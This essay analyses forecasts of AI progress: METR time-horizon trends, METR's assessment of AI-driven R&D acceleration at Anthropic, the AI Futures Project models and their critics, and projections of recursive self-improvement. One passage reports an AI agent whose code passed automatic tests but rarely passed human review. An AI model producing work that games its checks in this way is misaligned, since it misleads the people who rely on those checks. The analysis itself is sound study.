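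The single S-curve had by far the smallest error of the curves Ge and colleagues fitted. But they measured errors in the horizon itself, so the comparison depends almost entirely on the longest horizons. Missing GPT-5's horizon by 10% adds about 2,000 times as much to the squared error as missing GPT-2's by a factor of ten. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, which gives equal percentage errors equal weight. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison isn't fair, and that they tested the curves on the same 15 AI models they had used to fit them.

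The single S-curve failed almost at once. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which this one placed in June 2025. The best models around that date had horizons of one and a half to two hours, so the implied ceiling was roughly three to four hours. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes for that model, which came out within a week of the last model in the data. Claude Mythos Preview reached about 16 hours in May 2026, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

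The evidence for a plateau was briefly better at a stricter success rate. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as older models'. But that plateau didn't last either, since the technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, puts Mythos Preview at 4 hours on METR's 80% chart.

The model with two S-curves is harder to test because its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026, and by then METR's older tasks were too easy to measure the best models. OpenAI has since published a different kind of evidence, the perplexity of its models after pretraining. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

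If those figures are right, Ge and colleagues were correct that pretraining had stalled and that other methods had kept capabilities growing. But in their model the base levels off permanently, which didn't happen. Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's graph is a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI admits it had little unseen text to test on.

The view that reinforcement learning would run out of room to grow also implied a return to the old rate of progress in 2026 or 2027. There is little sign of that so far. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that Anthropic's index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. A slowdown may still come, but assuming one by now would have produced a worse forecast than extending the fast trend.

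The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, doubts that the recent gains are strong evidence of progress in language models themselves. He attributes many of them to tools such as code interpreters and programs that check a model's work, and points out that Mythos Preview was close to trend on Epoch AI's broader index. METR's chart can't show whether he is right because it measures the performance of the whole system. If he is, the future trend on the chart depends partly on how much those tools can improve.

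### When the tasks run out

Testing for a break requires accurate measurements of the newest models, but measurements of those models are the least accurate. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Timothy B. Lee (2026) gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The top of that range is almost four doublings above the bottom, or more than two years of progress at the old rate. Lee concluded in April that the apparent acceleration of the previous few months could be a statistical artefact.

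The range was so wide because METR had few tasks left that Opus 4.6 couldn't do. METR's Joel Becker, who remembered the estimate as about 14.5 hours, told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed it to 8 or 20 hours.

Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to make. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task costs $8,000 or more. Many programmers would also have to leave their jobs to do it. METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January set and estimated the times for the rest.

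The existing tasks stay useful for longer if models must meet a stricter success rate. Marcus notes that when the tasks are too easy to measure a model at a 50% success rate, the model can still fall short of 80% or 95% on many of them. But METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and very short ones, and that a few faulty tasks could badly distort the result.

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the measurements were never sound. METR had about three successful human timings per task, mostly from people its staff knew. Witkin also found that about a third of the task groups he could identify in the main dataset had published solutions, which models may have memorized. The small and unusual sample of people mostly affects the height of the curve. Memorization is a bigger problem for detecting a break, because newer models might have seen more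 of the solutions, but it could not easily explain gains on METR's private tasks.

### Benchmarks and work inside AI companies

In November 2026, Naam argued that the curves no longer reflected performance on real work. OpenAI and Google had published data on how often AI systems succeeded at tasks that their own employees gave them. The systems succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam had adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to account for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools. The corresponding estimates of METR's 80% horizon, based on capabilities indices, are roughly six and nine hours, or 41 and 33 times as long.

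METR had warned about part of this gap. Its tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and its timings are for newcomers to a project. Naam accepts that an expert in the relevant field could be up to ten times as fast. If the full factor of ten applies, the gap falls from 33- or 41-fold to 3- to 4-fold. That is about two doublings, or roughly eight months of progress at the recent rate.

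In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found a similar gap at Epoch AI. Six models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index, attempted tasks from the organisation's own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, the commentator Richard Hanania used Naam's chart to answer a critic who had cited METR's and Epoch AI's trends as evidence that very powerful AI is close.

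A constant gap would leave the growth rate unchanged, so Naam's claim that the gap is widening matters more to forecasters. At OpenAI, the 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolated curves did. If that continues, the benchmarks will become steadily less useful for predicting how much AI can contribute to research.

Four months is a short period, however, and employees choose which tasks to hand over. As models improve, people are likely to trust them with harder and vaguer work, which would hold down the success rate. This is the narrow Lucas critique again, since people's expectations of the models change the behaviour that produces the data. OpenAI could separate the improvement in models from the change in tasks by giving each new model the same sample of old requests.

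## AI systems speeding up AI research

The argument about Moore's Law predicts that a trend will rise above its old line once the technology it measures contributes to the research. When Yudkowsky and Kurzweil discussed this in 2001, they had no such trend to test it against. The nearest thing to a test so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. Anthropic's staff use Claude models to build the next Claude models, and METR tried to measure how much this had sped up progress.

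METR had access to Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, headcount, counts of merged code, spending on AI agents and staff surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews. It did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that they give it access to models and free use of them.

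### The steeper line

METR found that Anthropic's capabilities index, the AECI, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The estimate also depends on how difficulty is distributed across the tasks. If analysts assume the hardest tasks lie further apart on the scale, solving them counts as more progress. Different assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of them fitted the data about equally well.

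METR's overall judgement drew on evidence other than benchmarks. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They limited the claim to well-specified tasks. The earlier period began around the time of the 2024 acceleration that Epoch AI found, so the new speed-up comes on top of at least part of that earlier acceleration.

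### One jump or a lasting change

Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, scored far above its predecessors, but thezvi accepts that someone who saw only released models could argue that this was a single jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged. Such a jump might come from an unusually large model, for instance, in which case it would not repeat.

The table compares the two explanations in an invented example. The index gains one point a month at the old pace. In one case it also jumps by 6 points in the sixth month, and in the other it rises 1.9 times as fast from the start.

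| Months since October 2025 | Old pace | Old pace with one jump | 1.9 times the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 12 | 11.4 |
| 12 | 12 | 18 | 22.8 |
| 24 | 24 | 30 | 45.6 |

After six months, a single jump and a lasting change could not be told apart on any benchmark. After a year they differ by almost five months of progress at the old pace, so models from after the jump are the most useful for distinguishing them. METR had three such models. The Indian Express gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and says that their training finished between July and October. METR could place them on the same timeline as the public models by using the date when most Anthropic employees got access. With these models included, a lasting change looked more plausible than a single jump.

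A jump and a faster pace could also occur together. In the example, a jump of 4 points and a pace just under 1.6 times the old one would also give 22.8 points after twelve months. Forecasts that extended the 1.9-fold rate would then be too high, but by much less than if the whole gain had been a jump.

Another objection is that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. If its normal pace was 20% faster than METR measured, the ratio falls from 1.9 to about 1.6. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR raised this possibility itself, and also said that the index may overstate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

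METR had encountered the second problem when it ran an AI agent on a small set of real software tasks from its 2025 trial with human developers. The agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed human review. Limiting the claim to well-specified tasks avoids the objection only by narrowing the claim. Nobody has shown that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast at work that is hard to grade.

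### How much of the change came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, because it saw Anthropic's figures and concluded that compute had not grown faster than before. The company's training compute was already growing before October 2025, and continued growth at the same rate would have kept the index on its earlier trend.

That leaves several other explanations, including hiring, better methods and help from AI. In interviews with METR, one researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

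METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, AI had raised the pace from 1 to about 1.7, and other causes had added the remaining 0.2.

The 80% is METR's subjective estimate. METR weighed the possible causes against Anthropic's records and what its staff said, rather than using a statistical model, because there was no equivalent company working without AI to compare Anthropic with. An experiment could provide that comparison by giving AI tools to some randomly chosen teams or tasks and withholding them from others. But METR has found such trials hard to run because many developers now refuse to work without AI.

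Readers can't check the estimate. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redactions covered much of the analysis of bottlenecks and a detailed description of the data. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state where they depended on missing evidence. It wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public had to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal.

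Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. McCandlish accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster. That may well be true, but the redactions still leave the evidence for the steeper trend much more open than the evidence for its cause.

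The assessment also covers only one company, so a changing mix of companies can't explain METR's result. Such a change can make a combined trend speed up even if no company does. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share increased. However, METR's result can't establish that OpenAI or Google has sped up.

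### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic's estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research rose during 2026. In April, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview said the effect was "well short of" doubling the pace of progress. The August risk report said research was significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic had become less confident in this assessment, partly because its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further improvement.

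The central estimate in the private version of the August report was closer to a doubling, at just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration by a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators.

Anthropic uses a doubling as an early warning threshold in its safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR also thought the public report had understated the acceleration overall.

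Later estimates used newer models. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's report, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where the company stood in relation to its policy.

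### Why a twelvefold gain at work is not twelvefold progress

The figures from Anthropic's employees are far larger. In a March 2026 survey, the median respondent said AI had made them four times as productive. In informal polls in October, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about twelve times as productive on average, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

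METR treated these polls, in which people voted with emoji on Slack, as very weak evidence. It has reason to distrust such answers, because in its randomised trial of early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks for which they could use AI but believed that AI had made them faster. Models have improved a great deal since then, so we can infer little about 2026 from the slowdown, but people may still misjudge the size of their gain.

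Surveys can also mislead because of how they are designed and scored. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a survey to argue that its models could not yet automate research. METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer choices. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the report's conclusion because of other evidence.

Part of the dispute is about what "four times as productive" means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a strict test. AI has sped up Anthropic's labour fourfold if the company would be equally happy to have no help from AI and instead have every technical employee do four hours of work, including meetings, thinking and writing, in each hour. The essay considers a gain of this size very unlikely. An employee who finishes a piece of code in a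 quarter of the usual time could truthfully report a fourfold gain without meeting this test.

The amount of code merged is a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's impressions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. It adds that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because counting lines ignores their quality.

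METR's Thomas Kwa worked out what an eightfold rise would imply for a researcher's total output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions. The simplest version treats research as a combination of code and everything else:

output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time researchers spent on coding before AI. If β is one half and AI helps only with code, eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

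This result hardly depends on how well code can substitute for other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers shift time to other work when coding gets faster. They would then have to code about 23 times as fast to produce eight times the code, and the freed time would raise their total output 2.75-fold. If code is a good substitute, they spend more time coding, so a speed-up of less than fivefold is enough to explain the eightfold increase, and total output rises 2.9-fold.

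Longer code is a bigger problem. In METR's 2025 trial, developers seemed to write more lines per task when they could use AI, perhaps 1.8 times as many. If the same is true at Anthropic, the eightfold rise shrinks to about 4.4-fold, and output per researcher has only about doubled. People also use AI to write code they wouldn't have written by hand, such as code to diagram every dependency in a project. Kwa's central estimate, which allows for all this, is a gain of about 2.5 times from coding help alone.

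Overall research speeds up less than the researchers do because it also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

research speed = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

The table applies it with compute held constant.

| Speed-up of researchers | Where the figure comes from | Speed-up of research |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Kwa's central estimate | 1.7 |
| 2.8 | Eight times the code, taken at face value | 1.8 |
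| 3.5 | What a doubling of research speed requires | 2.0 |
| 4 | Staff survey, March 2026 | 2.1 |
| 12 | Staff polls, October 2026 | 3.9 |

The exponents are guesses, and the disagreement over how well labour can replace compute applies to them too. But speeding up labour alone clearly speeds up research by a smaller factor, because an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up instead of two days still has to wait for its training run.

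Research also accounts for only part of the improvement in AI models, because larger training runs contribute too. If the two contributed equally before the speedup, as they roughly do in the model Whitfill and colleagues used for time horizons, doubling the speed of research would make overall progress only 50% faster.

The same arithmetic also works backwards from METR's result. If AI had raised overall progress 1.7-fold with half of that progress coming from larger runs, research must have sped up about 2.4-fold. By Greenblatt's formula, researchers would have to be about five times as productive to achieve that. This is twice Kwa's estimate, but Kwa looked only at coding and at an earlier quarter, when models were weaker. It is also less than half the gain employees reported in October. With these assumptions, METR's finding is compatible with the staff's impression that AI helps them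 a great deal, although the twelvefold figure is probably much too high.

### Assistants that can't yet lead

Anthropic's staff told METR that the gains came mainly from AI assistance, with people still directing the research. They also described early signs of AI contributing more independently.

In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat, McCandlish says METR's view is that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Anthropic had made a similar point in April, writing in the Claude Mythos Preview system card (quoted by Kwa) that the speed-up was mainly in carrying out engineering work, not in research judgement.

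If people have to supply most of the good ideas, their time will limit how much AI can speed up research, however fast the models write code.

### What a doubling implies for the trend

METR's finding supports the first part of the argument about machine researchers. The trend steepened after AI began contributing to the work, and AI was probably the main reason. After one year, a forecast that extended the old trend from October 2025 would have been too low by almost a year of progress. Forecasters who relied on recent productivity gains could also have been too cautious. thezvi recalls that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

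The infinite series in Yudkowsky's example requires much more than one doubling of research effort. In the idea production function, a one-off doubling speeds up progress only temporarily, because further improvements become harder to find. If the returns to research, r, are 1, the technology ends up twice as advanced as it would have been, but its rate of improvement returns to what it was before.

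For algorithmic progress to stay at twice its old rate, effective research effort has to keep growing twice as fast. If adding people and computers had been tripling that effort each year, it would now have to grow 9-fold a year, so AI would have to add another factor of three every year. A company that gave its staff a coding assistant and then stopped improving it would speed up its progress only temporarily.

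AI progress can keep accelerating only if each gain in capability adds enough research effort to bring the next one sooner. Suppose a capability index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19. Next year it could rise by only 12 as the easy gains run out, by 19 again, or by 36. All three outcomes are consistent with the doubling that METR measured, because two growth rates aren't enough to predict whether the next will be higher.

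There is slight evidence that the slope is still increasing. The estimate rose from 1.7 to 1.9 when METR added the newest models, which suggests that those models lay above the line through the earlier ones. But the increase is small compared with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR also looked for bottlenecks and saw no evidence that algorithms, data or compute for training and experiments would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. It concluded there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration. However, its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it said it was not confident in the result.

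According to thezvi, a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without people, less than a year away. He also quotes Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's automation data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. These forecasts extend another surface trend, the share of research work that AI can do. Most of the work automated so far has been engineering, and that trend may not carry over to research judgement.

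## Forecasting from causes

Forecasters who doubt that a trend will last can model what drives it. They start from inputs such as chips, researchers and money, write equations for how these produce progress, and calculate the trend instead of assuming it. If compute growth slows or AI takes over part of the research, the forecast changes too. But many of the parameters in these equations have never been measured.

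The best-known forecasts of this kind come from the AI Futures Project. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent in 2027.

### From time horizons to dates

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released that December, calculates when AI will reach a series of milestones. The first is an automated coder, which could replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI company. The calculation runs roughly as follows:

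1. Guess what time horizon an automated coder needs, and count the doublings from today's horizon.
2. Estimate how much more effective compute each doubling takes. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so twice the compute and twice the efficiency make four times as much.
3. Simulate the growth of effective compute from projections of chips and staff, adding the help that AI gives to research.
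4. Read off the date when effective compute reaches the required level.

In an invented example, the best model has a horizon of 4 hours, and an automated coder needs a horizon of 1,024 hours, or about six working months. The horizon must therefore double eight times. Each doubling takes a threefold increase in effective compute, which grows 27-fold a year, so the horizon doubles three times a year. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes.

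| Change | Years until the automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | 2.7 |
| Chips run short, and effective compute grows 9-fold a year | 4 |
| AI speeds up research, and effective compute grows 81-fold a year | 2 |
| Each doubling takes 8% less progress than the last (on a logarithmic scale) | 2 |
| The automated coder needs a horizon 16 times as long | 4 |

After coding, the model covers research taste, the group's term for skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. By that stage, computing power for experiments is the main bottleneck, so further gains depend mostly on choosing better experiments. Progress then accelerates without extra compute only if AI's taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. With the median parameters of Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, taste does not improve fast enough, and each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the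 one before. But the doublings get shorter in 38% of the simulations, which draw the parameters at random from ranges.

The group says that only some of its parameter values rest on data and calls the others "intuitive guesses".

### Dates that moved in both directions

The model behind *AI 2027*, run with median parameters and an accelerating time horizon, put the arrival of a superhuman coder, a somewhat more demanding milestone, in January 2027. The December 2025 model put it in December 2031. According to the AI Futures Project, about two of the five years came from expecting less help from AI before coding is fully automated. In the old model, doubling the speed of research doubled the growth rate of software efficiency indefinitely, with no allowance for ideas becoming harder to find. Three other changes added about a year each: slower projected growth in compute and staff, accounting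 for the compute that experiments need, and new parameter estimates.

The changes to the model moved the group's views more than the new data did. That is worrying in a forecasting method, although the model's old treatment of diminishing returns was clearly wrong.

Then the dates moved earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the project's forecasters, changed his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. In the summer, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again. It also estimated that AI had progressed at 70 to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. At 75% of that speed, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

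By then the group wanted an alternative to time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs. Kokotajlo had wondered whether a one-month horizon would be enough or whether it would need to be 100 years. Those horizons are about ten doublings apart, or three and a half years of progress at four months per doubling.

Its preferred alternative was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In the simple version, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift from an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. If current uplift were only 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study that METR thought was biased downward, the same calculation would give 33 months. An uplift of 4, which Anthropic's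 staff had reported, would give 13 months.

A third method extended the relation between a company's revenue and its models' capability. All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for more confidence. The agreement is weak evidence, because the same people guessed the parameters for each method and each uses the same simulation of effective compute. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have leaned towards their existing views. They tried not to look at results while choosing parameters, but Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before setting his.

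### Investment that responds to returns

The AI Futures Project treats the future growth of compute as an input. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) instead calculates how much an economy would invest in AI, given what the investment will earn.

GATE simulates the world economy under a single planner, who wants to maximise people's consumption over time but values later consumption less. At every moment, the planner divides output between consumption, chips, research on hardware and software, and other capital. Investment in chips and research increases effective compute, which allows AI to do a larger share of the economy's tasks. That raises output, which pays for more investment. Each tenfold increase in training compute automates the same additional share of tasks, from a starting level up to full automation.

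GATE addresses the narrow Lucas critique by deriving investment from goals and constraints, as Lucas's followers recommended. Suppose a government taxes AI chips. A forecaster who extrapolates from past spending cannot work out how investment will respond, but GATE's planner recalculates all later investment to account for the tax.

The answer depends on what the planner knows. In the default version, the planner foresees the whole path of automation and so invests heavily straight away. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) lists the implied optimal investment for 2025 as about $25 trillion, while actual capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. The default run also has the world economy growing 23% in 2027, which Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* calls "far too aggressive to be plausible".

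Epoch AI therefore added optional features that restrain investment. One reduces the planner's estimate of what research achieves, since companies don't capture all the benefits of their discoveries. Another makes the planner uncertain how far automation can go. Suppose the planner thinks AI is equally likely to stop at 30% of tasks, stop at 60%, or eventually do everything. Until AI reaches 30%, the planner can't tell which case is true. Once AI passes 30%, the planner's estimate of the chance of full automation rises from a third to a half, and after 60% it rises to certainty. Investment can then surge even though the technology has kept improving at the same rate.

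But *GATE* assumes that full automation will happen, so the planner's doubts always prove unfounded. The model can't produce a collapse in confidence after a disappointing generation of AI models. It also has no rival companies, so it leaves out money a developer spends to avoid falling behind. GATE shows how expectations can change a compute trend, but its dates and sums depend on the beliefs the modeller has chosen for the planner.

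### The curve that reached infinity

The main objection to causal forecasts, including both of these models, is that they give a precise date even when the modeller has guessed many of the parameters. If the data determine only three of a model's ten parameters, the modeller has to guess the other seven, and a reader can't easily tell which guess produced the date. A more detailed model can contain more of these guesses. For instance, a model by Tom Davidson originally forecast human-level AI in 2040. With newer figures for compute and algorithmic progress, the same equations give the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project.

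In June 2025, a physicist who writes under the name titotal made this case against the model behind *AI 2027*. The main target was a faster-than-exponential curve that the forecasters had given a weight of about 45%. In it, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes t₁ months and each one takes d times as long as the last, infinitely many doublings take

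t₁ / (1 − d)

With a first doubling of 4.5 months and d = 0.9, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. The starting horizon doesn't appear in the formula, so the date is the same whether AI starts at 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. The table shows how much the results depend on d for a model that starts at 15 minutes.

| Each doubling takes | Months to a one-month horizon | Months to a ten-year horizon | Months to infinity |
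|---|---|---|---|
| The same time | 42 | 73 | Never |
| 5% less | 34 | 51 | 90 |
| 10% less | 28 | 37 | 45 |
| 20% less | 20 | 22 | 22.5 |

The forecasters chose 10% without estimating it from data, and in the original version they allowed for no uncertainty in it. titotal fitted another accelerating curve to METR's measurements, with the same number of parameters and an almost identical fit. By 2030, one curve reached infinity and the other gave a horizon of a few months.

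titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that research in 2022 had gone at about 0.6 times its unaided speed, as if AI tools had been slowing researchers down. This turned out to be a programming error. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the code had AI speeding up research 3.1-fold, when Lifland had intended 1.9-fold.

The forecasters replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. Fixing the error delayed the predicted arrival of a superhuman coder by nine months. All the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, along with a few of the group's own, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

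They still defended the accelerating curve and said they should have given it more weight. Because METR measures tasks in human working time, an AI that was better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If such an AI is possible with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. They also argued that longer tasks have more skills in common. Going from one minute to two may require new specialist knowledge, whereas going from 1,000 years to 2,000 mostly requires more of the same planning and error correction.

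They said that a forecaster who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the ease of a doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. That is a sensible fix, but it means that forecasters can no longer choose t₁ and d separately from the starting horizon, as they could in the original model.

The argument about infinity is a good reason to expect acceleration eventually, but it doesn't establish when. Lifland's intuition was that acceleration would become substantial at horizons of weeks to months. When he estimated the difficulty of each doubling without considering the effect on the curve, his estimates implied that the curve accelerated too much at short horizons. The group kept this type of curve because it found no better one that was as simple, but lowered the median reduction from 10% to 8%.

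Later measurements have not settled the matter. Starting from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in February 2025, and before any help from automated research, the original curve gives about an hour for November 2025 and about three hours for April 2026. The first figure was much too high, since Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, had a horizon of 27 minutes. The second was somewhat too low, since Claude Mythos Preview, released that April, had a horizon of 4 hours. An ordinary exponential with a doubling time of 4.5 months would also have been too high in November and too low in April.

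titotal was right that the data could not justify so specific a curve. But a forecaster who prefers an exponential has also chosen a value of d, namely 1. In Kokotajlo's version of the newer model, that choice alone delayed the automated coder by five years, to 2034. Keeping the exponential but using the recent doubling time of about four months brought it back to 2030.

titotal recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty over relying on such models. The forecasters agreed with the aim, but pointed out that people can't avoid betting on a date. Someone deciding whether to start law school, for example, has to assume something about how long lawyers' work will last. They argued that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. That is reasonable if the model comes with a table of what happens when the guesses change, and much less so if readers see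 only the date.

### Parameters that may not be structural

Measuring every parameter would not be enough, because the values may change with the regime, as they did in the forward-looking models that Estrella and Fuhrer tested. The AI Futures Project found this kind of problem in its own model. To estimate how much effective compute it takes to double the time horizon, it had assumed that current progress was as fast as it would have been with human researchers alone. By mid-2026, that was no longer a good approximation.

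Suppose time horizons double three times a year while effective compute grows 27-fold, partly because of AI's help. Each doubling then requires a threefold increase in effective compute. A forecaster who ignores AI's help might think that effective compute grew only 8-fold, and conclude that each doubling requires a twofold increase. If the forecaster's simulation then includes AI's help, so that effective compute grows 27-fold, it will produce almost five doublings a year instead of three, because the forecaster has counted AI's contribution twice. The group corrected this error in its summer update.

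A deeper problem with effective compute is that forecasters need a measure of capability to work out how efficient an algorithm is. If reinforcement learning improves programming much more than writing, its effect on effective compute depends on which of the two forecasters measure. The AI Futures Project now calls the idea that one number for training compute determines capability "increasingly fraught".

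Some parameters describe features of the economy that AI is likely to change. In *GATE*, for instance, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is a single constant, but Epoch AI expects the real relation to be more complicated and to change over time. It also says that evidence for the values of many key parameters is very limited.

Causal models are still useful when their parameters drift, because they show which changes would most affect the forecast. If a small change in research taste moves the forecast date by years and a large change in hiring hardly moves it, forecasters know to measure research taste. Lifland, Kokotajlo and a third colleague currently use median values of 2.3, 3 and 2.69 for how quickly AI's research taste improves with effective compute. Better tests of research taste could narrow that disagreement, while another year of time-horizon measurements might not.

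### A forecast of acceleration from 2025

Forecasters can also ask people to judge how a change in the process would affect the trend. In August 2025, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reported a pilot survey run with the Forecasting Research Institute. The participants were 8 people with expertise in AI or AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records on general questions.

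In the survey, the researchers asked how likely it was that AI progress would become at least three times as fast, meaning that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. They then asked how likely this would be if AI reached various levels of research ability.

| Condition | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
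|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The condition brought the experts' and superforecasters' estimates close together, mainly by raising the superforecasters'. Even then, both groups thought a threefold acceleration was unlikely. The experts thought it more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. Both groups thought faster growth in physical compute was unlikely and expected improvements made after pretraining to be the most likely source of acceleration.

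METR warns that these results are only suggestive. The sample was small, some individual answers differed by several orders of magnitude, and some participants seemed to have misunderstood the definition of effective compute.

A little over a year later, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. That is less than threefold, but the survey's baseline was an earlier and slower period. Ho and colleagues' capabilities index had already risen about twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Multiplying the two speed-ups gives nearly four times the pace before April 2024, or about two and a half times with METR's lower figure of 1.3 for the recent speed-up.

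This comparison is rough because it joins two different indices and assumes that a point on each represents the same proportional gain in effective compute at every level. The recent speed-up has also lasted only about a year, in one company's models, while the question requires two years. Still, medians of 8% and 20% now look too low.

The order of events was also unexpected. Progress accelerated while people were still directing Anthropic's research and before AI had clearly outdone them on month-long projects. A forecaster who assumed no acceleration until AI had clearly outdone people on such projects would have predicted it too late.

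### Mixing several regimes

A forecaster who can't tell which regime will hold can forecast under each one and weight the results. Suppose the best model has a time horizon of 16 hours. The forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that horizons go back to doubling every seven months, a 50% chance that they keep doubling every four months, and a 20% chance that AI research assistants shorten the doubling time to two months.

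| Doubling time | Weight | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 30% | 52 hours | 172 hours |
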